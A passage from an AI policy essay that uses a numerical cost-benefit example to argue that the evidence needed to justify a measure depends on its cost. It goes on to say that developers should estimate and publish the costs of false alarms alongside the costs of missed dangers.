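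*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to obtain. It quotes seventeen researchers who want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". Both positions can be right under the first cost rule, because the evidence needed depends on the measure. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm. A duty to report test results might cost 0.1 units and prevent 5 units of that harm, so it is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 2%. A halt might cost 20 and prevent 90, so it is worthwhile only above 18%. The reporting duty would also produce evidence about whether the halt is necessary.

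The consequences of a false alarm are at least as hard to estimate as those of a miss. Safeguards cost money and restrict what legitimate users can do, and a delay postpones whatever the model would have contributed to medicine, science or the economy. Caputo and colleagues think these lost benefits should count, but they note that the benefits are spread over many people and hard to predict. Nobody can say how likely one particular model is to help cure a cancer, or how to compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack. They therefore suggest concentrating on harm until researchers can measure benefits better.

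That is understandable, but a developer cannot leave F out of the calculation. Leaving it out treats F as zero, which makes the cut-off zero, and the developer should then hold back every model that has any chance of being dangerous. A company that releases models anyway has valued F above zero, and could publish a rough range for it along with the range for M.
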